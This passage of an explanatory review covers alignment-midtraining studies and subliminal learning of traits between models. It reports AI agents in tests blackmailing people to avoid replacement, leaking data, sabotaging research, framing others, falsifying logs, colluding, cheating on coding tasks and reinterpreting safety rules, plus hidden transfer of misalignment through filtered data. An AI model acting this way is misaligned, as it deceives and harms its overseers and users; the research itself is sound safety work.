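| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | – | – | 13.6 | 10.2 |

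On the held-out questions, documents about good behaviour lowered the rate from 39.6% to 5.9% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the gap was still 29 percentage points. Models trained on such documents only in the last billion tokens, half of them synthetic, got most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

The evidence that bad examples do lasting harm is weaker. Removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining data nearly halved the rate of bad choices on held-out questions before fine-tuning, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes models choose worse. Documents about bad behaviour also had a large effect if they came at the end of pretraining. But fine-tuning reduced that effect to about 4 points on the held-out questions, not much more than the measurement error.

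When the same kind of documents appeared throughout pretraining, the fine-tuned model chose the bad option half as often as the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that early exposure to undesirable behaviour makes that behaviour easier to suppress in later training.

Another limitation is that the good documents may add much less to a stronger model. Without them, Olmo 3 reached about the same rate as the researchers' best model. The researchers had copied most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning recipe, but Olmo 3 also had far more pretraining and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

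Documents about well-behaved AI systems did not make the models more knowledgeable. Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, stayed at 10% to 11%, while MMLU scores fell from 53% to 51% when the documents ran throughout training and to 47% when they came late. The average over seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points. Each version had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

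### What a choice between two written options can show

A model that picked at random would choose the bad option 50% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary web text chose it 45% of the time. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position, although the researchers averaged over both orders. So part of the fall from 45% to 9% may come from learning to tell the options apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because documents about bad behaviour raised the rate to 73.5%, which means they changed which option the model favoured.

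A model can also know which option is good without being disposed to choose it. GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they asked it to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. They reasonably take this as evidence that the questions have clear answers. It also shows that a capable model can produce either score, depending on which character the prompt asks for.

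A low rate is therefore good evidence of what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose when given a list of options. In real work, no one lists the options, so a model would have to notice an opportunity to deceive someone and then act on it or not over many steps. The 6.9-billion-parameter models weren't capable enough to be tested this way.

The held-out questions are also fairly close to the training text. The same model wrote both in the same format, and they cover many of the same risks. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, it worked much less well. They suggest this may be mainly because the original documents were more similar to the test, though many of the tokens in the stories are also about plot and scenery.

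The effect of this pretraining lasted through one kind of fine-tuning but not another. Fine-tuning on about 730 million more tokens of programming and multiple-choice data left the rates roughly unchanged. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports made all four main models broadly misaligned, and the one trained on good examples had no consistent advantage.

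### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes using the same documents in a training pipeline closer to that of a commercial product. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems (roughly 340 million tokens) and another on as many documents about badly behaved ones, and skipped this stage for the third. They then fine-tuned all three and trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, but left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

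On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than before, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three scored much better than the original models. Some of the documents' effect therefore survived extensive reinforcement learning, at least on questions like those the documents were based on.

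The researchers then ran seven chat tests, which measured, among other things, whether a model follows OpenAI's published rules, deceives users in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, or blackmails someone who plans to replace it. The versions trained on good and bad examples did about equally well on five of the tests. The version trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. On all seven tests, both versions did at least as well as the version trained without the documents.

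In the agentic tests, models used tools or wrote code instead of only answering. One group of tests came from the Apollo Research suite for covert actions, and the other consisted of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The three versions' average scores across these tests didn't differ significantly. The version trained on good examples did best on the tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on the test that involved checking a long document.

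#### Concepts or values

On the multiple-choice questions, good and bad examples moved the model in opposite directions from the untreated version, as expected if the documents mainly taught values. But on the chat tests, both kinds of example helped or did no harm. The most natural explanation is that both taught the same concepts. A story about a monitor that finds a security flaw explains what oversight is and how an AI could undermine it, whether the monitor reports the flaw or stays silent.

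The formula above shows why learning the concepts alone could help. Suppose the model distinguishes the two characters only weakly, so that one hides the flaw 50% of the time and the other 30%. Moving the first character's weight from 0.4 to 0.1 then lowers the predicted rate only from 38% to 32%. If the model distinguishes them sharply, with rates of 90% and 5%, the same shift lowers the predicted rate from 39% to 13.5%. Later training can therefore reduce the rate more once the model has learned the distinction, regardless of which documents taught it.

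OpenAI similarly hypothesises that the documents make alignment failures more salient, helping a model learn good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This would also fit the odd result in the earlier study, where a model pretrained on bad examples throughout ended up better than one trained on ordinary web text. But the reinforcement learning here rewarded only reasoning tasks, so it isn't obvious what would have shifted the weights towards the good character. Still, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during this training.

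Some of the improvement on chat tests may come from the extra training itself rather than the content of the documents. The untreated model did not go through this stage of training, and OpenAI did not train a control model on 340 million tokens about something else. The documents also describe many AI safety tests, so they may have made the models better at recognising when they are being tested. The researchers raise this possibility but did not measure it.

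The test covered only one set of documents, added at one stage. OpenAI suggests trying adding documents earlier and using other kinds of text, including text that teaches a model the specific rules it should follow.

### Documents compared with questions and answers

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether the form of the training text matters. They chose to teach compassion towards animals because standard alignment training pays little attention to it and so would be less likely to obscure the result. They fine-tuned two copies of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 examples each. They trained one copy on reports and policy papers that presented empathy for animals as something well-trained AI systems naturally develop, and the other on users' questions with compassionate answers.

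The ANIMA test has 26 questions about situations such as farming, wildlife management and meeting an unknown species. An LLM judge marks each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for the copy trained on questions and answers.

The copy trained on documents learned from about 5.12 million relevant tokens, compared with 0.19 million for the copy trained on questions and answers. The documents were much longer, and for the questions and answers the loss covered only the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. This 27-fold difference in the amount of training could explain the documents' large advantage even if the format had no effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and describe the result as a comparison of whole training procedures.

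Another weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. In a separate experiment, documents by the same Gemini model led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for those by Grok 4 Fast and 38.4% for those by Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute the difference to data quality, but they have not yet checked the judge against human experts.

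A better-controlled experiment trained one model on documents about animal welfare and a control model on documents about urban density that were made in the same way. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, against 44.8% for the control. It also showed more compassion towards people, whom the animal documents never mentioned. In another comparison, documents that linked compassion to AI systems worked better than documents that only praised concern for welfare. This fits the idea that a model learns what to expect of AI systems in particular.

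In the main comparison, the documents' 36-point lead over questions and answers didn't last. After further fine-tuning on 2,500 ordinary instructions, the scores were 47.9% for documents and 41.7% for questions and answers. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that documents are the more robust method, but these results are poor support for that.

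Tice and colleagues' models kept their advantage through two million conversations. The animal study's researchers suggest that the difference may arise because they started from a finished assistant rather than a base model. The amount of text is another likely reason, since Tice and colleagues used at least about 500 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the animal study.

### Reflections from the start of pretraining

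In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put the assistant's own reactions into the pretraining text, rather than describing the assistant from outside. They selected about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus and inserted a short comment into each. Half of the selected text, by token count, came from documents flagged as harmful. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, guided by a written list of principles called a constitution. For example, if a web page recommended a fraud, the comment might object and cite the principle against deception.

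The same marker came before each comment and, later, before the assistant's answers in fine-tuning. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so they made up about half a percent of the text.

The main comparison was between three models with 3 billion parameters: one trained with the comments throughout pretraining, one with the same comments only in midtraining, and one without them. All three were then fine-tuned identically on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the same character. In one test, the models had to pick the only one of four options that complied with the constitution. The model trained with comments throughout got 66.7% right, and the one trained without them got 55.2%.

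A harder test, AI Risk, used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should reveal faked results in a drug trial if that means withdrawing the drug from patients. The researchers measured how often a model preferred the risky action. The table shows how much better the model with comments throughout did than each alternative, in percentage points. It also includes smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens.

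| Test and comparison model | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk, no comments | 2 | 18 |
| AI Risk, comments only in midtraining | 4 | 19 |
| Hardest constitution questions, no comments | 6 | 18 |
| Hardest constitution questions, comments only in midtraining | 7 | 14 |

For the larger models, comments added only in midtraining improved resistance to jailbreaks at least as much as early ones, but they didn't help with the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues argue that the advantage of starting early grows with scale. Two model sizes with one run each can't establish a trend, but the result does mean that a failure in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one would fail.

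#### What fine-tuning has to add

Before fine-tuning, the comments made little visible difference. On the constitution test, the larger model with comments throughout scored 52.1% and the one without them 49.3%, and on AI Risk they were 2.8 points apart. Most of the difference appeared after fine-tuning. The difference also depended on the fine-tuning answers matching the character in the comments. When the researchers used the original answers from existing datasets, the advantage on AI Risk did not appear.

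The model without comments had exactly the same fine-tuning as the model with comments but improved much less, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement. For more direct evidence, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for it. The model with comments throughout still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without them never did. The first model's knowledge of the article must have come from pretraining, although the test measured only whether it cited the article, which is easier than following it.

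These tests share the weakness of the earlier multiple-choice questions. When asked to answer the constitution questions with a letter, the small models chose the first option about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the letters with the options in different orders, which can reveal a preference too weak to show up in an ordinary answer. They also used only the 42.8% of risk labels in the original set of dilemmas that they judged clearly correct.

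The improvement did not extend to dilemmas about accepting human correction, where the model without comments did best. Many safety researchers consider accepting correction particularly important because it lets developers fix a model's other problems.

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late in training worked nearly as well as adding them early, whereas Minder and colleagues found that values had to be introduced early. Differences between their tests may explain the disagreement. Late training may be enough for situations that closely resemble the training text, such as the questions the documents were based on or a typical jailbreak, but not for unfamiliar dilemmas. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, since it added its documents late and they had little effect on tests that did not resemble them. But OpenAI's model also went through heavy reinforcement learning, which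 Minder and colleagues did not try and which they name as an open problem for their method.

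## Documents that explain a model's rules, and a test of whether they hold

The documents in the last section mostly showed how AI systems in general might behave. Developers also write rules for their own models. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Developers usually teach these rules by fine-tuning the model on examples of an assistant following them. But a set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule, so a model can learn the right answers and still learn the wrong rule.

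In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) propose adding a training stage before a model is fine-tuned on example conversations. Language models write a varied collection of documents that discuss the rules the model should follow and the reasons for them, and the model trains on these documents as ordinary text. If the method works, the documents influence which lesson the model takes from the conversations.

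A formula from probability theory shows how this could happen. Suppose two motives, $m_1$ and $m_2$, could both explain the examples $D$. A learner that compares the motives by how well they predict the examples ends up with the odds

$$\frac{P(m_1\mid D)}{P(m_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid m_1)}{P(D\mid m_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior, the odds before the learner has seen any examples. If both motives predict the examples equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the final odds equal the prior. Midtraining on documents is an attempt to set that prior. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the formula is a useful standard for judging the experiments.

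### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In Li and colleagues' demonstration, the fine-tuning conversations express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, or because they favour American ones. The researchers wrote a spec for each reason and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations.

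The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the cheese conversations. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly. The researchers repeated the training four times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

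Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to reproduce this in six models. They wanted to separate two effects. Documents that link cheese to American values could make a model more pro-American all by themselves. The more interesting claim is that the documents change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. To measure this, let $T$ be how strongly a model shows the value, with one subscript for the documents and one for the cheese conversations (1 if the model trained on them, 0 if not):

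$$\Delta=T_{11}-T_{01}-T_{10}+T_{00}$$

If the effects of the two kinds of training simply add up, $\Delta$ is zero. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for American values (0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04). These were single training runs, and the team had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code. The effect seems to be real in some models, but a developer couldn't rely on it.

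### Agents that learn they may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested for agentic misalignment, which is closer to what safety researchers worry about. In this test, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning conversations were all single questions with answers that followed the spec, and none resembled this scenario. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

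With documents and fine-tuning together, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on answers with written reasoning but no documents, much like the first stage of deliberative alignment. This left rates of 48% and 14%. The documents therefore made a large difference for the older Qwen2.5 and a smaller one for Qwen3, where fine-tuning alone had already prevented most of the harmful actions.

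With 41 million tokens of documents, the models also needed only between a tenth and a sixtieth as many examples to match the results of fine-tuning alone. But when Qwen3 trained on the largest sets of examples with reasoning, up to 80,000, fine-tuning alone caught up and both rates approached zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the method might not help when models get heavy reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

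Another experiment tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. Three specs shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations, and one added subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

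### Examples that give their reasons

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning examples in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing others for crimes in invented scenarios. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a similar chance to misbehave and didn't. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

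The researchers then gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. However, the instructions also asked for openness and deference to people, so the new answers may have expressed better values as well as explaining them more fully.

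An even less similar dataset worked equally well. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. Three million tokens of this data brought the rate to about 1%, a result that had taken about 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios. Most of the benefit depended on one step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

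These results suggest that the first dataset taught a narrow habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of the first kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. When the researchers turned documents into questions and answers with the same content, models learned the facts in the constitution less well and made up more details about it. The two formats gave closer results on open-ended questions about values.

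These results come from a company's own models, data and tests, and outsiders can't repeat most of them. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations, and that the methods don't replace good reinforcement learning.

### A charter, a cheaper crew and 164 examples

None of these experiments shows how firmly a model holds the values it gets from documents. Baines and colleagues designed a test for this, set in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk could follow a charter, which requires sharing the work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions cost. Or it could choose the cheapest crew, which makes the most profit because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

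In one fine-tuning example, a voyage needs three sailors for five days and has a difficulty of 4. The crew called Kest has a skill rating of 5 and the other four crews are rated 2 or 3, so only Kest qualifies under the charter. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next crew, Uvara. A clerk would therefore pick Kest whether the motive was following the charter or making a profit. The model learns to answer with only the crew's name in a fixed format. The test uses cases where the two motives lead to different choices. For example, if Kest charged 200 coins more, the charter would still require Kest, but Uvara would be more profitable.

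The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control on unrelated text. The documents totalled 190 million tokens over four passes. The models then went through a short stage of general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 voyage examples. In some versions, the researchers replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflict. Each cell below gives the percentage of test decisions that followed the charter, then the percentage that followed profit. In the remaining decisions, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

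| Midtraining text | All examples fit both motives | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90, 7 | 13, 82 | 92, 5 |
| Unrelated | 37, 55 | 5, 92 | 77, 9 |
| About profit | 5, 92 | 0, 62 | 38, 46 |

When every example fitted both motives, the documents determined which one the model followed. This matches the cheese result, but in a much larger model and with a more complicated set of rules. However, 164 conflicting examples reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. Increasing the documents about the charter to a billion tokens only raised the rate after the same 164 examples to 17%.

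How well the documents worked depended on the model's size. They had no effect on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter version followed the charter 75% of the time after the ambiguous examples, compared with 43% for its control. After the conflicting examples, it followed the charter only 5% of the time, slightly less than its control.

#### How much evidence the 2% contained

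Baines and colleagues emphasise how small the conflicting data was next to the 190 million tokens of midtraining text. They give its size as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix, all tiny by comparison. The 164 examples were each 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so they should total between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The model learned only from the answers, which made up about 2% of that, or roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

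Token counts are a poor measure of evidence, though. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they could not show which was right. All 164 examples that could separate the motives fitted only the profit motive. Suppose a clerk with either motive makes the choice that fits that motive nine times out of ten and the other choice once. Each of these 164 examples then divides the odds in favour of the charter by nine. A learner that began 1,000 to 1 in favour of the charter would be about 59 to 1 against it after five of them.

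By that standard, it would have been more surprising if the model had kept to the charter. The control model also changed a lot, from 37% to 77% when the 164 examples favoured the charter and to 5% when they favoured profit. So the result shows that a few clear examples can change a model substantially, and that the documents did little to prevent this. That is still a problem for developers, who want a model's values to survive some mistaken examples in a large dataset.

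A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. Baines and colleagues repeated the agentic misalignment study with Qwen2.5-32B and replaced some of the good answers with answers that went against the spec. The good answers were unambiguous, but replacing 2% of them raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. Replacing 20% raised it to 67%, the same as for the original model. Qwen3 was less sensitive, and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers were bad.

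The documents still helped. Without them, the rate for Qwen2.5 with 2% bad answers was 65%, about twice as high. Li and colleagues had found their models more resistant to bad examples than this. However, their curve began at about 50% with no bad examples, while another of their results for the same condition was 5%. Baines and colleagues got 6% for that condition, and think the high starting point of Li's curve left too little room for the rate to rise.

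### Rules that the examples never showed

No developer can demonstrate every situation a model will meet, so one of the main hopes for midtraining is that a model will apply rules it has only read about. The trading charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples where the charter conflicts with profit and the choice follows the charter. Only five of the rules ever affect the choice in these examples. The other two, including a limit of three voyages a week, appeared only in the documents.

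Both the midtrained models and the controls learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents added nothing there. On the two undemonstrated rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 27B. Even with the documents, GLM broke these two rules nearly half the time, although its fine-tuning data contained no examples that favoured profit.

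Part of the gain came from worked cases in the documents. About half of the charter documents contained one, such as a memo explaining that one of four tied crews should get a voyage because it had the most deferrals that quarter. The researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions of the same total length, and they write that this "reduced" the gains by a factor of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. This could mean that 73% of GLM's gain remained or that 73% disappeared.

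In a related experiment with clearer results, the researchers removed the worked cases for every rule and then fine-tuned Gemma 12B on examples that fitted both motives. The original documents had raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. Documents without worked cases raised it only to 37%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on the cases. This partly fits Anthropic's experience, since its stories also showed characters acting on their principles, though they described the characters' reasons too.

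In another test, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, with eight unusual rules. The fine-tuning programs followed four of them, such as ending each line with two semicolons. The other four, such as writing AND in capitals, appeared only in the documents. GLM's use of these four fell during fine-tuning, from about 75% to 50% in the version with the most midtraining text. The model may have learned from the fine-tuning programs to write code without them.

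In the same test, the models got better at solving problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, but in almost all cases they solved them without using those rules, for instance by multiplying two matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator. The improvement had at first looked like evidence that the models had learned to apply the rules.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

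To test reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason. They measured how midtraining had changed the parameters of a Gemma 4 base model and added the same changes to the finished assistant, which has 26 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a control, according to their full results table. Their main text gives the gain as 34%. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of cases, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8%.

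When the model did reason in writing, it started with a moderate advantage over its control, but the advantage shrank slightly during training. In its reasoning, the model often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, and used it to narrow the options, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers can't say whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Kutasov and colleagues found the opposite with a small Claude model. The benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and each kind of training strengthened the other's effect. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the training rewarded different things. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, the subject of the documents. In the trading task, the model earned the reward whichever motive it acted on. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on reasoning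 tasks was neutral in the same way, which may be why so little of its documents' effect remained.

### Stated values or a weak prior

Baines and colleagues gave chat questions to two of the GLM models that had trained on charter documents. One had followed the charter in 90% of the voyage tests and the other, with its 164 conflicting examples, in only 13%, but their chat answers were almost the same. They were equally accurate about the rules and recited them about as often when asked how they would choose a crew. They were also about equally likely to bring the charter's rules into unrelated decisions, such as how to choose between two nurses, and to choose rules over profit in general questions, such as whether to honour a fairness policy when another supplier is cheaper.

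The documents may have taught the models what to say about the charter, while the fine-tuning examples determined how they acted. A prompting test gives this some support: reminding midtrained Gemma models to follow the charter by name had no significant effect on their choices, and only listing the rules in full did. If the models had adopted the charter as a goal, naming it might have been enough to change their choices. However, the result would be the same if the models had failed to recall the rules at the right moment.

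The documents may instead have given the models a real disposition, which stronger evidence then outweighed. The results with purely ambiguous examples are hard to explain otherwise. Those examples gave no reason to prefer the charter, yet the model still followed it 90% of the time, even as the researchers raised the price of the charter's choice. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model followed the charter less as that choice became more expensive.

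The profit documents had a clearer lasting effect. After 164 examples in favour of the charter, the model trained on those documents chose profit 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. Baines and colleagues write that conflicting examples reversed the preference in both directions, but in this case the model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter.

A weak prior explains more of these results than the idea that the models had only learned to state the values. Under either explanation, someone testing a finished model has the same problem, because the chat questions couldn't distinguish a model that nearly always followed the charter from one that seldom did. Kutasov and colleagues describe a related gap at Anthropic. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did.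 They take this as a sign that the model hadn't fully identified with the character in the documents.

### How far the test applies to commercial models

Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work and expect that leading developers have more effective ones. They ran most of their experiments only once and mainly in one simple setting. Their instruction training used a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full recipe and left out the recipe's later stages.

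The voyage examples gave a crew's name without an explanation, which looks like an especially important difference from Anthropic's approach. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar kind of example least effective. The voyage researchers saw no strong effect when they added phrases to the answers, such as a note that the clerk had signed off "under the Charter". But such phrases only mention the rules, without explaining why they favour one crew. A fairer comparison would include 8,192 answers with proper reasons, followed by the same 164 conflicting examples.

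Released models offer only indirect evidence. *SpecEval* proposes that, at a minimum, a developer's models should consistently satisfy the developer's published rules when its own models are the judges. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 forum post, reports that all 16 models tested as agents took actions that their makers' usage policies prohibit. The rates ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine models took such actions in most runs. However, usage policies are mainly addressed to customers, and developers may not have trained their models on them.

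The blackmail test has become less informative as models have improved on it. Anthropic has since published a wider search of simulated workplaces, in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

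## Traits passed on through text that does not show them

Training can change a model's dispositions even when the text neither explains values, as the documents in the last section did, nor shows decisions, as the voyage examples did. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026.

In the main experiment, the teacher is an ordinary assistant with an added instruction such as "You love owls." The teacher continues a short list of numbers. In one example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the continuation begins 654, 823, 571. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the same assistant, without the instruction, and trains on the remaining lists. It then answers many versions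 of a question about its favourite animal.

After this training, students named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without it (Particle.news, *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or solved math problems. When Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, its students gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations (Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, 2026). One of these answers, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep," became the title of a news report by Hughes.

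Training on any list of numbers might change a model's preferences, so the control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher that was not told to favor an animal. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Numbers from biased teachers raised the probability of the chosen animal by 3.0 percentage points on average over the course of training, while numbers from neutral teachers raised it by 0.03 points. The gain varied a lot between models. It was 9.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and slightly negative for the smallest Qwen.

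Another control uses teachers with the opposite attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers told to love owls named them as their favourite 9% of the time, and students of teachers told to hate owls never did. For the colour crimson, the rates were 65% and 3%. But students of the teachers told to hate the trait also gave it a higher probability than the original model did. So some of what the numbers pass on is the subject itself, regardless of the teacher's attitude to it.

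### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and let $L$ be any loss the teacher trains on, such as one that falls as the model expresses more fondness for owls. The teacher takes one small step to lower this loss, which moves its parameters to $\theta_0+\varepsilon d$, where $d=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$. On an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output changes by about $\varepsilon Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output on that input responds to each parameter.

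The student then takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output on the numbers and the teacher's. This changes its parameters by

$$\Delta\theta_S\approx\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd$$

and changes its loss on owls by

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta_S\approx-\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\leq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so for small enough steps, imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher on owls too. The only exception is when the teacher's step had no effect on its numbers.

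A hypothetical model has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its fondness for owls is $a$, and it writes the number $2a+b$. Training on owls raises the teacher's $a$ by 0.1, which raises its number by 0.2. With $\eta=0.1$, one training step towards that number raises the student's $a$ by 0.04 and its $b$ by 0.02, so training only on a number makes the student fonder of owls. If the student were a different model that wrote $-2a+b$, the same 0.2 difference would lower its $a$ by 0.04 and make it less fond of owls.

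The theorem assumes that both models start from identical parameters and that the teacher has taken only one small step. It also assumes that the student takes one small step to match the teacher's full output, meaning the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The input can be anything. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be too small to notice.

Real students train for hundreds of steps or more, usually on written tokens rather than probabilities, and researchers filter the text before training. Instructing the teacher also doesn't change its parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment.

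Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how a student model can pick up a teacher model's love of cats from numbers the teacher wrote. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, the numbers lost nearly all of their effect on the student. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference for cats.

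This would also explain why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, the more an animal's vector changed the original model's stated preference, the more students tended to pick up a preference for that animal, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for four animals had no effect on the original model, and students didn't pick up a preference for any of those four.

Blank and colleagues cite an experiment that traced the effect to the few places where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. An earlier proposal was that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of particular numbers, but the effect persisted in the experiment without those numbers.

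### Transfer between different models

In the original study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill, counting the letters in a string of words, would pass between model families. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated requests, and a student from the Nemotron family trained on them. The student counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

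Feng and colleagues found that preferences can transfer weakly even between different base models. They also discuss phantom transfer, a related effect in which a student model picks up a teacher's bias from its answers to ordinary requests after a filter has removed references to the bias. This effect can occur across model families, but follow-up work found subtle traces of the bias in the text, which people and LLM judges can often identify.

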